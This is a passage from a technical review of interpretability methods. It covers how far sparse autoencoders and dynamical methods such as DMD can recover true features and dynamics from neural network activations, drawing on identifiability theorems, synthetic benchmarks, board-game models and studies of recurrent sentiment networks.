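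The result did not hold for every model. At one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the dictionary entries beat deletion only 48% of the time, even though this SAE reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did. On RWKV-7, a third design, the rate was about 45%. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a dictionary entry can replace a write. Even where the method succeeds, the special dictionary may be unnecessary. At one head of the small Qwen model, an ordinary SAE whose entries Young converted to rank-1 matrices after training did as well (91.4% against 91.3%). Fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

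With a recurrent state, a researcher can calculate how long a write lasts instead of estimating it. If we ignore the smaller correction from later keys, a write made at token $t_0$ has faded by token $t$ to a fraction

$$G = \prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s$$

of its original size. A gate of 0.99 at every token would leave 37% after 100 tokens. The gates depend on the text, so the same write can last longer in one passage than in another, which a Persistent SAE with one $\lambda_j$ per feature cannot represent.

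Young multiplied $G$ by two dot products, one measuring how well the reading query matches the entry and the other measuring how well the entry matches a given output word. Without any fitted constants, the product predicted the change in the word's score with a median $R^2$ of 0.98 across eight entries. The same formula was less accurate than predicting the mean on Mamba-2 and on the larger Qwen model.

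The formula can also be used to steer the model, within limits. Young used it to choose a direction for a target word, then wrote that direction into the state at three successive tokens, at three times the normal size. Words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every 20-token continuation, up from a third of them. Words that did not belong in the context never appeared. The writes at this head seem to matter little in ordinary text. In 20 passages, deleting every write that matched one of the two main classes of dictionary entry raised the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

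## Mathematical results on what each method can recover

A decomposition is *identifiable* if enough data would determine its parts uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as their order. To study this, researchers assume a model of how activations arise and ask whether a different decomposition could fit them equally well.

### One code per activation

Suppose the dictionary $D$ is known and every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features. If an activation had two different codes $z$ and $z'$, then $D(z - z')$ would be zero. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, some set of at most $2k$ columns of $D$ would be linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The code is therefore unique if every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent. The converse also holds, because splitting a dependence among $2k$ columns into two halves gives two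 codes for the same activation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this condition as $\text{spark}(D) > 2k$, where the *spark* is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns.

For the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, any two are independent, so codes with one active feature are unique. Guaranteeing uniqueness for codes with two active features would require four independent directions, and a plane has at most two. This is why $d_1 + d_2$ had the second code $-d_3$.

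The condition is easy to satisfy in a large space. Any $d$ directions drawn at random in $d$ dimensions are independent with probability 1, so a random dictionary only needs $2k \le d$. Checking a particular dictionary is hard, because computing the spark is NP-hard. With 16,384 features and $k = 20$, an exhaustive check would have to test about $4 \times 10^{120}$ sets of 40 columns.

Exact independence also gives little protection once reconstruction is imperfect. Two directions 20 degrees apart are independent, but swapping one for the other changes a one-feature activation by only 12% of its squared length, which is less than the error that many SAEs leave anyway. The *restricted isometry property* is a stronger condition that allows for error. It requires

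$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$ and some small $\delta$, so that any few columns are nearly perpendicular.

This is also impractical to check for every possible combination. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require it only for combinations that occur in the data, a weaker condition that researchers can measure on a trained SAE. They prove that codes are then nearly unique, provided reconstruction is accurate and the features occur in varied combinations. They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, because for some dictionaries, whichever continuous encoder is used, another encoder reconstructs activations equally well but uses different features for some of them.

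### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed that the same condition on $2k$ columns is enough, given the right data. Let $y_i = Aa_i$, where $A$ has $m$ columns and each $a_i$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Suppose that another dictionary $B$ of the same size also reproduces every $y_i$ exactly with at most $k$ features. With enough suitably varied samples,

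$$A = BPD,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them, possibly changing their signs. $B$ does not have to satisfy the condition itself, and it does not matter which algorithm found it.

The proof for $k = 2$ is geometric. Activations that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. A rival dictionary has finitely many pairs of features, so if each plane contains enough activations, several activations in that plane must use the same rival pair, and that pair must therefore span the plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1.

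The theorem requires samples from every combination of $k$ features. If the strengths are random, $k+1$ samples per combination are enough, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in all. Hillar and Sommer also construct a set of codes that works for every suitable $A$, using $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples. For ten features with two active at a time, these formulas give 135 and 4,050 activations. For 16,384 features with 20 active, even the smaller number is about $2 \times 10^{67}$, and no SAE trains on more than a tiny fraction of that many. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer mention simulations in which much less data was enough. The theorem also assumes that training finds a perfect solution, which gradient descent may never do.

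Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers an unknown number of features, including more features than dimensions, and identifies the smallest set that explains the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the SAE loss in the limit where almost every activation contains at most one feature, if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, so the theorem could not apply if Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, really had 16,384 features in one layer.

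### Conditions that real activations may break

The most troublesome condition is that features must occur in every combination. The absorption example violates it, because the "short" feature never occurs without the "starts with S" feature. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition than Hillar and Sommer's, but it still requires that, for each feature, two activations can share that feature and no other. The example violates this condition too, because any two activations that share "short" also share "starts with S".

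The unique solution can be the wrong dictionary. Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both with fixed strengths, so that the data contain only $a$ and $a + s$. The dictionaries $\{a, s\}$ and $\{a, a+s\}$ both fit if each activation may use two features, but only the second fits if each may use one. In that case, it is unique up to order and scale by Hillar and Sommer's theorem. This is the absorbed dictionary that Chanin and colleagues found. An SAE could return it in every run without separating the two properties.

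Trained dictionaries can also violate the condition on columns. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions, because feature strengths cannot be negative. Two exact opposites are linearly dependent, so the condition already fails for $k = 1$. Requiring nonnegative strengths removes the obvious ambiguity, but the classical theorems don't use that requirement. One remedy is to keep the $k$ encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, so that one direction can represent both.

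Real activations may not be sparse sums, as with the weekday circle. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore studies what properties any optimal dictionary must have, without assuming that sparse features produced the data. This kind of theorem seems more useful for language models, because nobody knows whether a true dictionary exists for them.

### Nonlinear factors and the value of order

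The theorems above assume that features add up linearly. If an unknown nonlinear function mixes the factors, even perfect knowledge of the distribution of activations may not be enough to recover them. Suppose two independent factors produce each activation through a one-to-one function $x = f(s_1, s_2)$. We can transform each factor to have a standard normal distribution, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The rotated factors are still independent, because their joint distribution is circularly symmetric, and a different function maps them to the same activations. But each rotated factor is a mixture of the two original factors.

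Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that changes over time can remove this ambiguity. Their method divides a time series into segments, trains a network to recognise which segment each data point came from, and applies linear independent component analysis to the features the network learns. If the factors' distributions vary suitably between segments, the method recovers each factor up to a transformation of that factor alone.

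For example, let two factors have variances 4 and 1 in one segment, and 1 and 4 in the next. A 45-degree rotation mixes them, giving a covariance of 1.5 in the first segment and −1.5 in the second. These average to zero, so the mixing produces a correlation within each segment but not in the pooled data.

Sparse changes can provide the same kind of information. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), by Klindt and colleagues, relies on factors that usually change little between adjacent video frames but occasionally jump. If one factor jumps while the others barely move, the change is mostly along that factor's axis, and a rotated set of factors would spread the jump over several of them.

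These results show that the order of activations contains information that a static method discards. However, they assume a one-to-one mapping, which allows no more factors than dimensions, so they don't provide a guarantee for the overcomplete dictionaries of temporal SAEs.

### What survives a change of coordinates

For a linear step rule $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$, the question is how much of $A$ depends on the coordinates. If $y = Tx$ for an invertible matrix $T$, the same sequence obeys

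$$y_{k+1} = TAT^{-1}y_k.$$

If $Av = \lambda v$, then $TAT^{-1}(Tv) = \lambda\,Tv$, so the eigenvalue is the same in both coordinate systems and the mode $v$ becomes $Tv$.

The matrix in the earlier two-mode example had 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.4 in the upper right corner. In the coordinates $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2$, the matrix becomes diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.5. Its eigenvalues haven't changed, but the modes, which were 45 degrees apart, are now perpendicular.

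This freedom arises when a method learns its own coordinates, as a Koopman autoencoder does. Two autoencoders could then learn different matrices and different latent modes but the same eigenvalues. Plain DMD on recorded activations doesn't have this freedom because its coordinates are fixed.

### Dhor and Chen's recovery theorem

Dhor and Chen use this fact to make a claim about transformers. Their lifted model of one layer is

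$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) = A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell,$$

where $\Psi$ lists the chosen functions of the activation and $u_\ell$ is the attention module's output. Their main condition, *invariance*, is the earlier requirement for an exact lifted rule: for any fixed input, each listed function must become a weighted sum of listed functions. The eigenvalues of $A$ then stay the same if someone replaces the functions with independent weighted sums of them.

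Dhor and Chen prove that the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to $M^{-1/2}$, where $M$ is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the error. Their proof shows that averages over $M$ samples approach their true values at this rate, that the least-squares estimate of $A$ therefore does too, and that an error of size $\epsilon$ in $A$ moves each eigenvalue by at most $\kappa\epsilon$. The factor $\kappa$ is the condition number of the matrix of modes, which is 1 if the modes are perpendicular and grows as they get closer to being linearly dependent. They also prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate.

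Modes are much harder to recover than eigenvalues, because a tiny change in $A$ can mix two modes whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. For GPT-2 small, the formulas require about $10^7$ samples to guarantee the eigenvalues and $6 \times 10^{16}$ to guarantee the modes. Both figures are rough because the formulas contain an unknown constant. In practice, the guarantee covers only the eigenvalues, which are numbers such as 0.9, and not the modes, which are the directions a researcher would want to interpret.

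Invariance holds only approximately for real transformers. Even with the functions Dhor and Chen designed for this purpose, the fitted rule missed the next lifted state by 15–30% of its size. This causes a bias that more data cannot remove. The eigenvalues also depend on the list of functions as well as on the network. In the earlier example where $x_1$ shrinks to $0.9x_1$, a list containing only $x_1$ gives the eigenvalue 0.9, while a list containing only $x_1^2$ gives 0.81, even though both lists satisfy invariance exactly.

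The theorem also assumes that the input is uncorrelated with the lifted state. Across the three models, the state explained only 8–22% of the variation in attention outputs, but the most strongly related pair of directions had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.96. This high correlation is why removing the predictable part of the input changed the eigenvalues so much.

The recovery theorem treats each layer separately, so it does not need one matrix for all layers. This matters because the eigenvalues of adjacent layers typically differed 3 to 12 times as much as those fitted to two halves of the data for the same layer. But Dhor and Chen's formula for how a change $\delta$ spreads over $n$ layers, $A^n\delta$, does need a shared matrix. Without one, their theorem still makes each layer's eigenvalues identifiable, but we can infer little from them about what persists across several layers.

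### Modes and directions of variance

A matrix is *normal* if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Dhor and Chen prove that if $A$ is non-normal and its eigenvalues are distinct, its modes cannot all coincide with the principal directions of the lifted states. Principal directions are perpendicular, so if each were a mode, $A$ would have a full set of perpendicular modes and would be normal.

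The theorem covers a single stable matrix, with every eigenvalue below 1 in magnitude, applied repeatedly to random inputs. These conditions look doubtful for transformers, given the eigenvalues of 1.1 to 1.3 measured for the growth of activations. However, the argument uses only one property of the covariance, that its principal directions are perpendicular, so it would work equally well for one layer's matrix and the covariance at that layer.

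The theorem doesn't specify the size of the difference. If the two-mode system above receives fresh random input of equal strength in both coordinates at each step, its principal directions converge to −4 and 86 degrees. The modes are at 0 and 45 degrees, so the first principal direction, which has the greatest variance, nearly matches the slow mode, while the second is 41 degrees from the nearest mode. Changing the off-diagonal entry from −0.4 to −4 puts the second principal direction about 83 degrees or more from both modes. Dhor and Chen show that this angle approaches 90 degrees as the entry grows in magnitude.

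Unlike eigenvalues, non-normality depends on the coordinates, as the diagonal version of the same system shows. The fitted matrices were strongly non-normal, with condition numbers of 79, 38 and 495 in the three models. But Dhor and Chen measured these after rescaling the lifted functions to be uncorrelated with roughly equal variance. This rescaling removes most differences in variance between directions, so the condition numbers give little information about where the principal components of the original activations lie. The theorem also does not predict which set of directions matters more to the network's behaviour, and in Dhor and Chen's ablations the principal components had the larger effect.

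### Are SAE features unidentifiable by design?

Dhor and Chen argue that SAEs vary from run to run because the SAE loss does not include the next layer, so nothing requires the learned features to satisfy invariance. This appears to conflict with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, in which the dictionary is unique even though the next layer is not involved.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem concerns the directions and codes that reproduce the activations at one place in the network, while Dhor and Chen's concerns the eigenvalues of a rule that carries functions of the activation to the next layer. A dictionary can be unique even if the next layer takes its features outside their span. Two different lists of functions give the same eigenvalues if they have the same span.

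Dhor and Chen prove that their own guarantee does not cover SAEs, but this does not rule out some other guarantee that does. Consistent with the proof, adding a penalty for violating invariance in their experiments made the eigenvalues more repeatable and the SAE's features less so. Reconstruction error, features that always occur together and imperfect training may better explain why SAE features vary, because each breaks a condition of the theorems about dictionaries.

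### Persistence borrowed from the text

Step rules have an identifiability problem of their own when a researcher leaves out the input. Suppose a network has one hidden number that follows

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + u_t,$$

and the input $u_t$ comes from a text whose subject changes slowly. Let $u_t$ have variance 1 and equal 0.8 times its previous value plus fresh noise. A researcher who records only $h$ and fits $h_{t+1} \approx a\,h_t$ obtains, with unlimited data,

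$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_{t+1}, h_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_t)} = 0.5 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u_t, h_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_t)}.$$

The last term is positive because $h_t$ contains earlier inputs, which are positively correlated with the current one. If $c$ is the covariance of $h_t$ with the current input and $V$ is the variance of $h_t$, substituting the two rules gives $c = 0.8(0.5c + 1)$, so $c = 1.33$, and $V = 0.25V + c + 1$, so $V = 3.11$. The fitted coefficient is therefore $0.5 + c/V = 0.5 + 0.43 = 0.93$. This implies a half-life of more than nine steps, but the network's actual half-life is one step.

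With a network coefficient $\alpha$ and an input autocorrelation $\rho$, the same calculation gives

$$a = \frac{\alpha + \rho}{1 + \alpha\rho}.$$

A network with no memory would appear to have a coefficient of 0.8 on this text. The formula is also symmetric, so a network with a coefficient of 0.8 reading a text with an autocorrelation of 0.5 would also give 0.93.

Delay stacking does not solve the problem. Using the last two values of $h$ gives

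$$h_{t+1} = 1.3\,h_t - 0.4\,h_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.8. Both numbers are now correct, but nothing in the recorded states shows which belongs to the network and which to the text. Recording $u_t$ and fitting its effect together with that of $h_t$ recovers 0.5 exactly. For a recurrent network this is straightforward, because the researcher knows the input tokens.

### Eigenvalues that the system does not have

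A poor choice of lifting functions can produce false eigenvalues, called spectral pollution, even without any outside input. Suppose a state moves around a circle by 36 degrees per step, and the only lifting function is its horizontal coordinate, $\cos\theta$. The best fit over the whole circle multiplies this coordinate by $\cos 36° \approx 0.81$ at each step. This implies a mode with a half-life of 3.3 steps, although nothing in the system decays. Adding $\sin\theta$ as a second lifting function gives the correct pair of eigenvalues, with magnitude 1 and angles of ±36 degrees.

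*Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022), by Colbrook and colleagues, adds a test for such cases. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the fitted matrix comes with a function $g$ that should simply be multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step. The method measures the relative error

$$\frac{\|\mathcal{K}g - \lambda g\|}{\|g\|}$$

over the recorded states and discards any eigenvalue whose error exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the circle example, the false eigenvalue has an error of 0.59 and the two correct ones have an error of zero. The test also removes eigenvalues that are inaccurate because of numerical errors, which non-normal matrices tend to amplify.

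This test works well for a closed system, but unrecorded inputs add to the error whether or not the eigenvalue is right. In the hidden-number example, the biased coefficient of 0.93 has a relative error of 0.37. If the inputs were unrelated from one step to the next, the fit would correctly return 0.5, but with a relative error of 0.87. A researcher who applied the test to hidden states alone, with a tolerance of 0.5, would therefore keep the incorrect eigenvalue of 0.93 and discard the correct value of 0.5.

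## Tests on systems whose true structure is known

Theorems describe what an ideal method would recover from ideal data, so researchers test trained methods on activations whose structure they know. They choose a set of feature directions or a step rule, generate activations from it, run the method on the activations alone, and measure how much of the chosen structure it recovers. Dictionary studies mostly use two scores. The direction score is the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest learned one, so a perfect match scores 1. The detection score is the F1 of each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles.

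Failing such a test is usually more informative than passing it. If a method cannot find sparse linear features in data that contain nothing else, there is little reason to trust it on messier data. A success, however, may depend on details of the data that the designer guessed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap and correlate, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model. Failures can also mislead if the artificial data are harder to decompose than real activations.

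### Planted dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions, with strengths around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, matching the data. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

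In a second version, the most common features appeared in one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its hard limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

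They also argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because the features in their test occur independently. Their results cast some doubt on this, since making the frequencies more realistic improved recovery for three of the four designs. The planted features are also very crowded. If we measure a feature's strength by projecting onto its true direction, the 20 or so active features add interference that is typically almost half the size of the feature. A threshold high enough to let through only 20 of the 3,180 absent features would miss more than half of the active ones.

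Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is less crowded and more structured. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the same calculation gives interference of about a fifth. A direction's largest overlap with any other averages 0.15, compared with about 0.37 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Most features belong to one of 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and siblings can't be active together, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". On average 34 features are active at once, and the most common appear in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. The SAEs have 4,096 entries, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer entries than there are true features.

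Of the SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best detection score, about 0.88, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. In every SAE design, allowing more active features reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Reconstruction and recovery diverged most clearly in *Matching Pursuit* SAEs, which choose features one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what remains of the activation. They explained the most variance but had poor direction and detection scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other designs explained less variance. The Matching Pursuit SAEs had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps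 between directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. The table gives results for SAEs with 20 and with 100 active features. Recovery is the average direction score.

| Design | Variance explained, 20 active | Variance explained, 100 active | Recovery, 20 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
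| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Ranking the eight SAEs by variance explained gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with a single swap between near-ties. Within this group, better reconstruction was therefore a good sign of better recovery, and the pattern broke only with a design that had a more flexible encoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite the eight SAEs' results as further evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery, and an SAE can indeed explain 89% of the variance while scoring only about 0.5 on recovery.

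The two studies also differ on Matryoshka SAEs, which recovered features best in one and worst in the other. The studies used different training settings and recovery scores, so it is still unclear from these tests which design is best.

### One-pass encoders or poor dictionaries?

Vafaii and colleagues (October 2026) attribute part of the problem to the encoder. They prove that a single weighted sum cannot give the exact probability of an overlapping feature. The proof covers JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs but not TopK SAEs, because in TopK a feature's activity depends on all the other encoder outputs. This is consistent with TopK's better recovery in the table, but it doesn't prove the cause.

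The repeated updates in BeFOND, the method without an encoder from Vafaii and colleagues, are a form of *explaining away*. Wet grass is evidence for both rain and a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain explains both and the sprinkler becomes less likely. BeFOND treats overlapping features the same way. Vafaii and colleagues tested it on the synthetic benchmark, reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 to make the features overlap more. BeFOND had the best direction scores at every level of overlap, and its scores fell only modestly as overlap grew. Removing the interactions between features reduced recovery, especially when overlap was high, which is good evidence that inference matters.

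BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Ordinary gradient descent updates a feature's direction in proportion to how often the feature is active. When frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest to shrink its error by the same fraction. BeFOND rescales the updates to correct for this, and the correction is exact under idealised conditions. With one dictionary entry per true feature, BeFOND scored higher than every tested SAE on feature directions, overall detection and detection of the rarest quarter of features.

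The encoder is probably the smaller part of the problem at the benchmark's standard level of overlap. A logistic regression classifier applies one weighted sum and a threshold, like a single unit of an SAE encoder, and these classifiers scored 0.974. An encoder of this form can therefore detect features much better than the best SAE, which scored 0.88, so most of the gap must come from how SAEs learn without labels. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Vitória Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who replaced an SAE's encoder with iterative inference, kept the learned dictionary and found that recovery still fell short. BeFOND also currently takes 12–14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

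On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL and BatchTopK scored 0.748. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language. These scores are evidence about recovery only to the extent that true features score higher on RAVEL than arbitrary ones.

### Checking the usual scores

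*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked three standard tests by building artificial versions with known features. It applied them to 35 trained SAEs and to an *oracle* whose directions and activations were exactly right. One test, *sparse probing*, trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few SAE features. Its scores followed direction scores, which measure how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones, fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. But the probing scores saturated. With 16 features per classifier, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single planted features, while direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

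The other two tests did badly. *Spurious correlation removal* measures how well deleting features removes a deliberate bias from a classifier. At its standard setting, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether deleting features damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with direction recovery. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated descriptions of features this way, because they need a real language model or real text.

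Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores on real activations by restricting what the SAE could learn. They froze its dictionary directions at random values, froze its encoder weights at random values, or let each dictionary direction move only slightly from its random start. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each fully frozen version, the results are from whichever of two kinds of random start explained more variance.

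| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions written by a language model predicted when a feature was active almost as accurately for nearly frozen SAEs (0.88) as for trained ones (0.90). The paper's conclusion that the random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Over two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, with three runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Where the difference was not significant, three runs are too few to show that the scores are equal.

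The nearly frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because it can still learn noisy versions of real features. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fully frozen directions are a stricter baseline, and RAVEL distinguishes the trained SAE from them, while probing hardly does.

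A good score on probing or automated description is therefore weak evidence of feature recovery unless it clearly beats a frozen SAE's score on the same test, though these baselines do not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing. TopK's advantage on planted features did not carry over to these tests, since its frozen versions were also competitive.

### Board games

Networks trained on board games are a compromise between artificial data and language. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned to predict moves from written records of chess and Othello games. The records never show the board, but the moves determine it, so a researcher can list thousands of true statements such as "there is a knight on f3".

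They used two scores. *Coverage* is the F1 of the best single feature for each statement, averaged over statements. *Board reconstruction* measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from features that rarely give false alarms. SAEs did far better on the trained networks than on networks with random weights, so the features reflected something the networks had learned. But they did worse than linear classifiers trained on the true board, the same ordering as on planted dictionaries.

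Here researchers know the true state of the game, but not the network's internal variables. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that an Othello network represents whether a square holds the current player's piece or the opponent's, rather than whether the piece is black or white. A test based only on colours would have counted a faithful feature as wrong. The researcher's list of statements is therefore a guess about what the network represents, though a much better informed one than is possible for ordinary text.

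### Curved concepts

In the tests with planted directions, every feature was a straight line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026) instead planted 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, six each of line segments, flat disks, circles, spheres, tori, helices, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls. Each activation was the sum of points from a few shapes, plus noise. The study trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries and varied the number of active features.

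It distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE *captures* a shape if one small group of directions rebuilds every point on it. It *shatters* the shape if different regions use almost entirely different features. *Dilution* is in between, where the features for different regions overlap but no small group is enough for the whole shape. Capture was best with about four active features per activation. The SAE shattered the shapes with fewer active features and diluted them with more.

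Even outside the best setting, the shapes could be recovered from groups of SAE features, though no single feature displayed them. The study found these groups by fitting a statistical model of which features switch on together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. The groups matched the planted shapes, and decoding each group reproduced its shape.

The study then examined five SAE designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. It kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and on average these still diluted the shapes. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a concept even when there were already many more features than dimensions in the concept. Many of the features for the year concept responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years,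 while others represented the decade.

The true shape of a concept in Llama is not known in advance, so it had to be estimated using PCA on prompts chosen to vary that concept. The SAEs trained on Llama had 64 to 256 active features. The best value in the artificial data, four, gives no target for a language model because nobody knows how many concepts one Llama activation contains. Grouping features by when they were active also worked on Llama, but grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not, although that comparison used only three concepts with three features each.

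### Recovering dynamics

The classic test for dynamical methods is the three-bit flip-flop task, which Sussillo and Barak used in 2013. A recurrent network receives occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and must output the sign of the latest pulse on each. This requires it to store any one of eight combinations of signs until the next pulse. Sussillo and Barak searched for the network's fixed points and found eight stable ones, one for each memory, and unstable *saddle points* between them that govern how the network switches between memories.

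This is a success, but only part of the answer was known beforehand. The task requires eight lasting states, so a missing one would have revealed a failure. The task does not determine the number or position of the saddle points, because the network learns how to move between memories during training rather than having this specified by the researcher. The search also used the network's update function, which made the problem easier than fitting a rule to recorded activity.

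The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, which Christopher Versteeg and colleagues released in 2025, addresses that harder problem. They designed it for neuroscience, where researchers record neurons without knowing the circuit. The benchmark trains artificial networks on tasks, including the flip-flop, and generates simulated recordings from them. The method being tested must then infer the networks' hidden states and dynamics from the recordings. The benchmark scores these inferences separately from how well the method predicts the recordings, because a model can predict activity well and still contain dynamics that the original network lacks.

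William Qian and colleagues showed in 2024 how this can happen when a researcher records only some of a circuit's neurons. They fitted "student" networks to part of the activity of simulated "teacher" networks. Some teachers passed activity forward from one group of neurons to the next and had no attractors, which are stable memory states that hold activity in place. The students could reproduce these teachers' recorded activity and still develop attractors.

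A small example shows why. Suppose ten neurons pass a pulse down a chain, one neuron per step, and an eleventh neuron adds up their activity. The eleventh neuron stays at 1 for ten steps and then drops to 0. The circuit has no lasting memory, and all its eigenvalues are zero. If we record only the eleventh neuron and fit $y_{t+1} \approx a\,y_t$, nine of the ten transitions from an active state go from 1 to 1, so

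$$a = \frac{\sum_t y_{t+1}\,y_t}{\sum_t y_t^2} = \frac{9}{10}.$$

The fitted rule implies a memory that fades with a half-life of 6.6 steps, and its squared error is 10% of the signal's squared size. With a chain of 100 neurons, the coefficient is 0.99 and the error is 1%, so the fit improves as the false memory gets longer. Recording all the neurons would solve the problem, because DMD would then return the correct matrix, whose eigenvalues are all zero.

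These studies show that a model can predict well and still have the wrong mechanism, but they do not measure how often this happens. The risk is easier to control in an artificial network than in a brain, because a researcher can record every unit. Many dynamical studies of language models nevertheless observe only part of the system, either by following a single layer or by keeping only the leading principal components.

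## Observational studies of trained networks

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a network trained on real text, so researchers cannot score a method against it. Observational studies instead record activations while the network runs normally and look for regularities, such as a mode that follows the sentiment of a review or a feature that responds to one topic. A simpler explanation often predicts the same regularity, so the results depend heavily on which controls a study includes.

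### One slow mode or several

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. In an untrained LSTM, the variance was spread over many more components.

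They found about 500 fixed points for each architecture with the input held at zero. The points lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve, roughly parallel to the readout weights, which turn the hidden state into a sentiment score. This curve is called a *line attractor* because nearby states quickly move onto it and then stay roughly in place. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. The position on the line is therefore a running count of positive against negative evidence.

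Linearising the network around a fixed point shows how the count works. If the network reads a word with vector $x$ at $k$ steps before the end, the word's contribution to the final state along the slowest mode is

$$\lambda_1^k\, r_1\,(\ell_1^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x).$$

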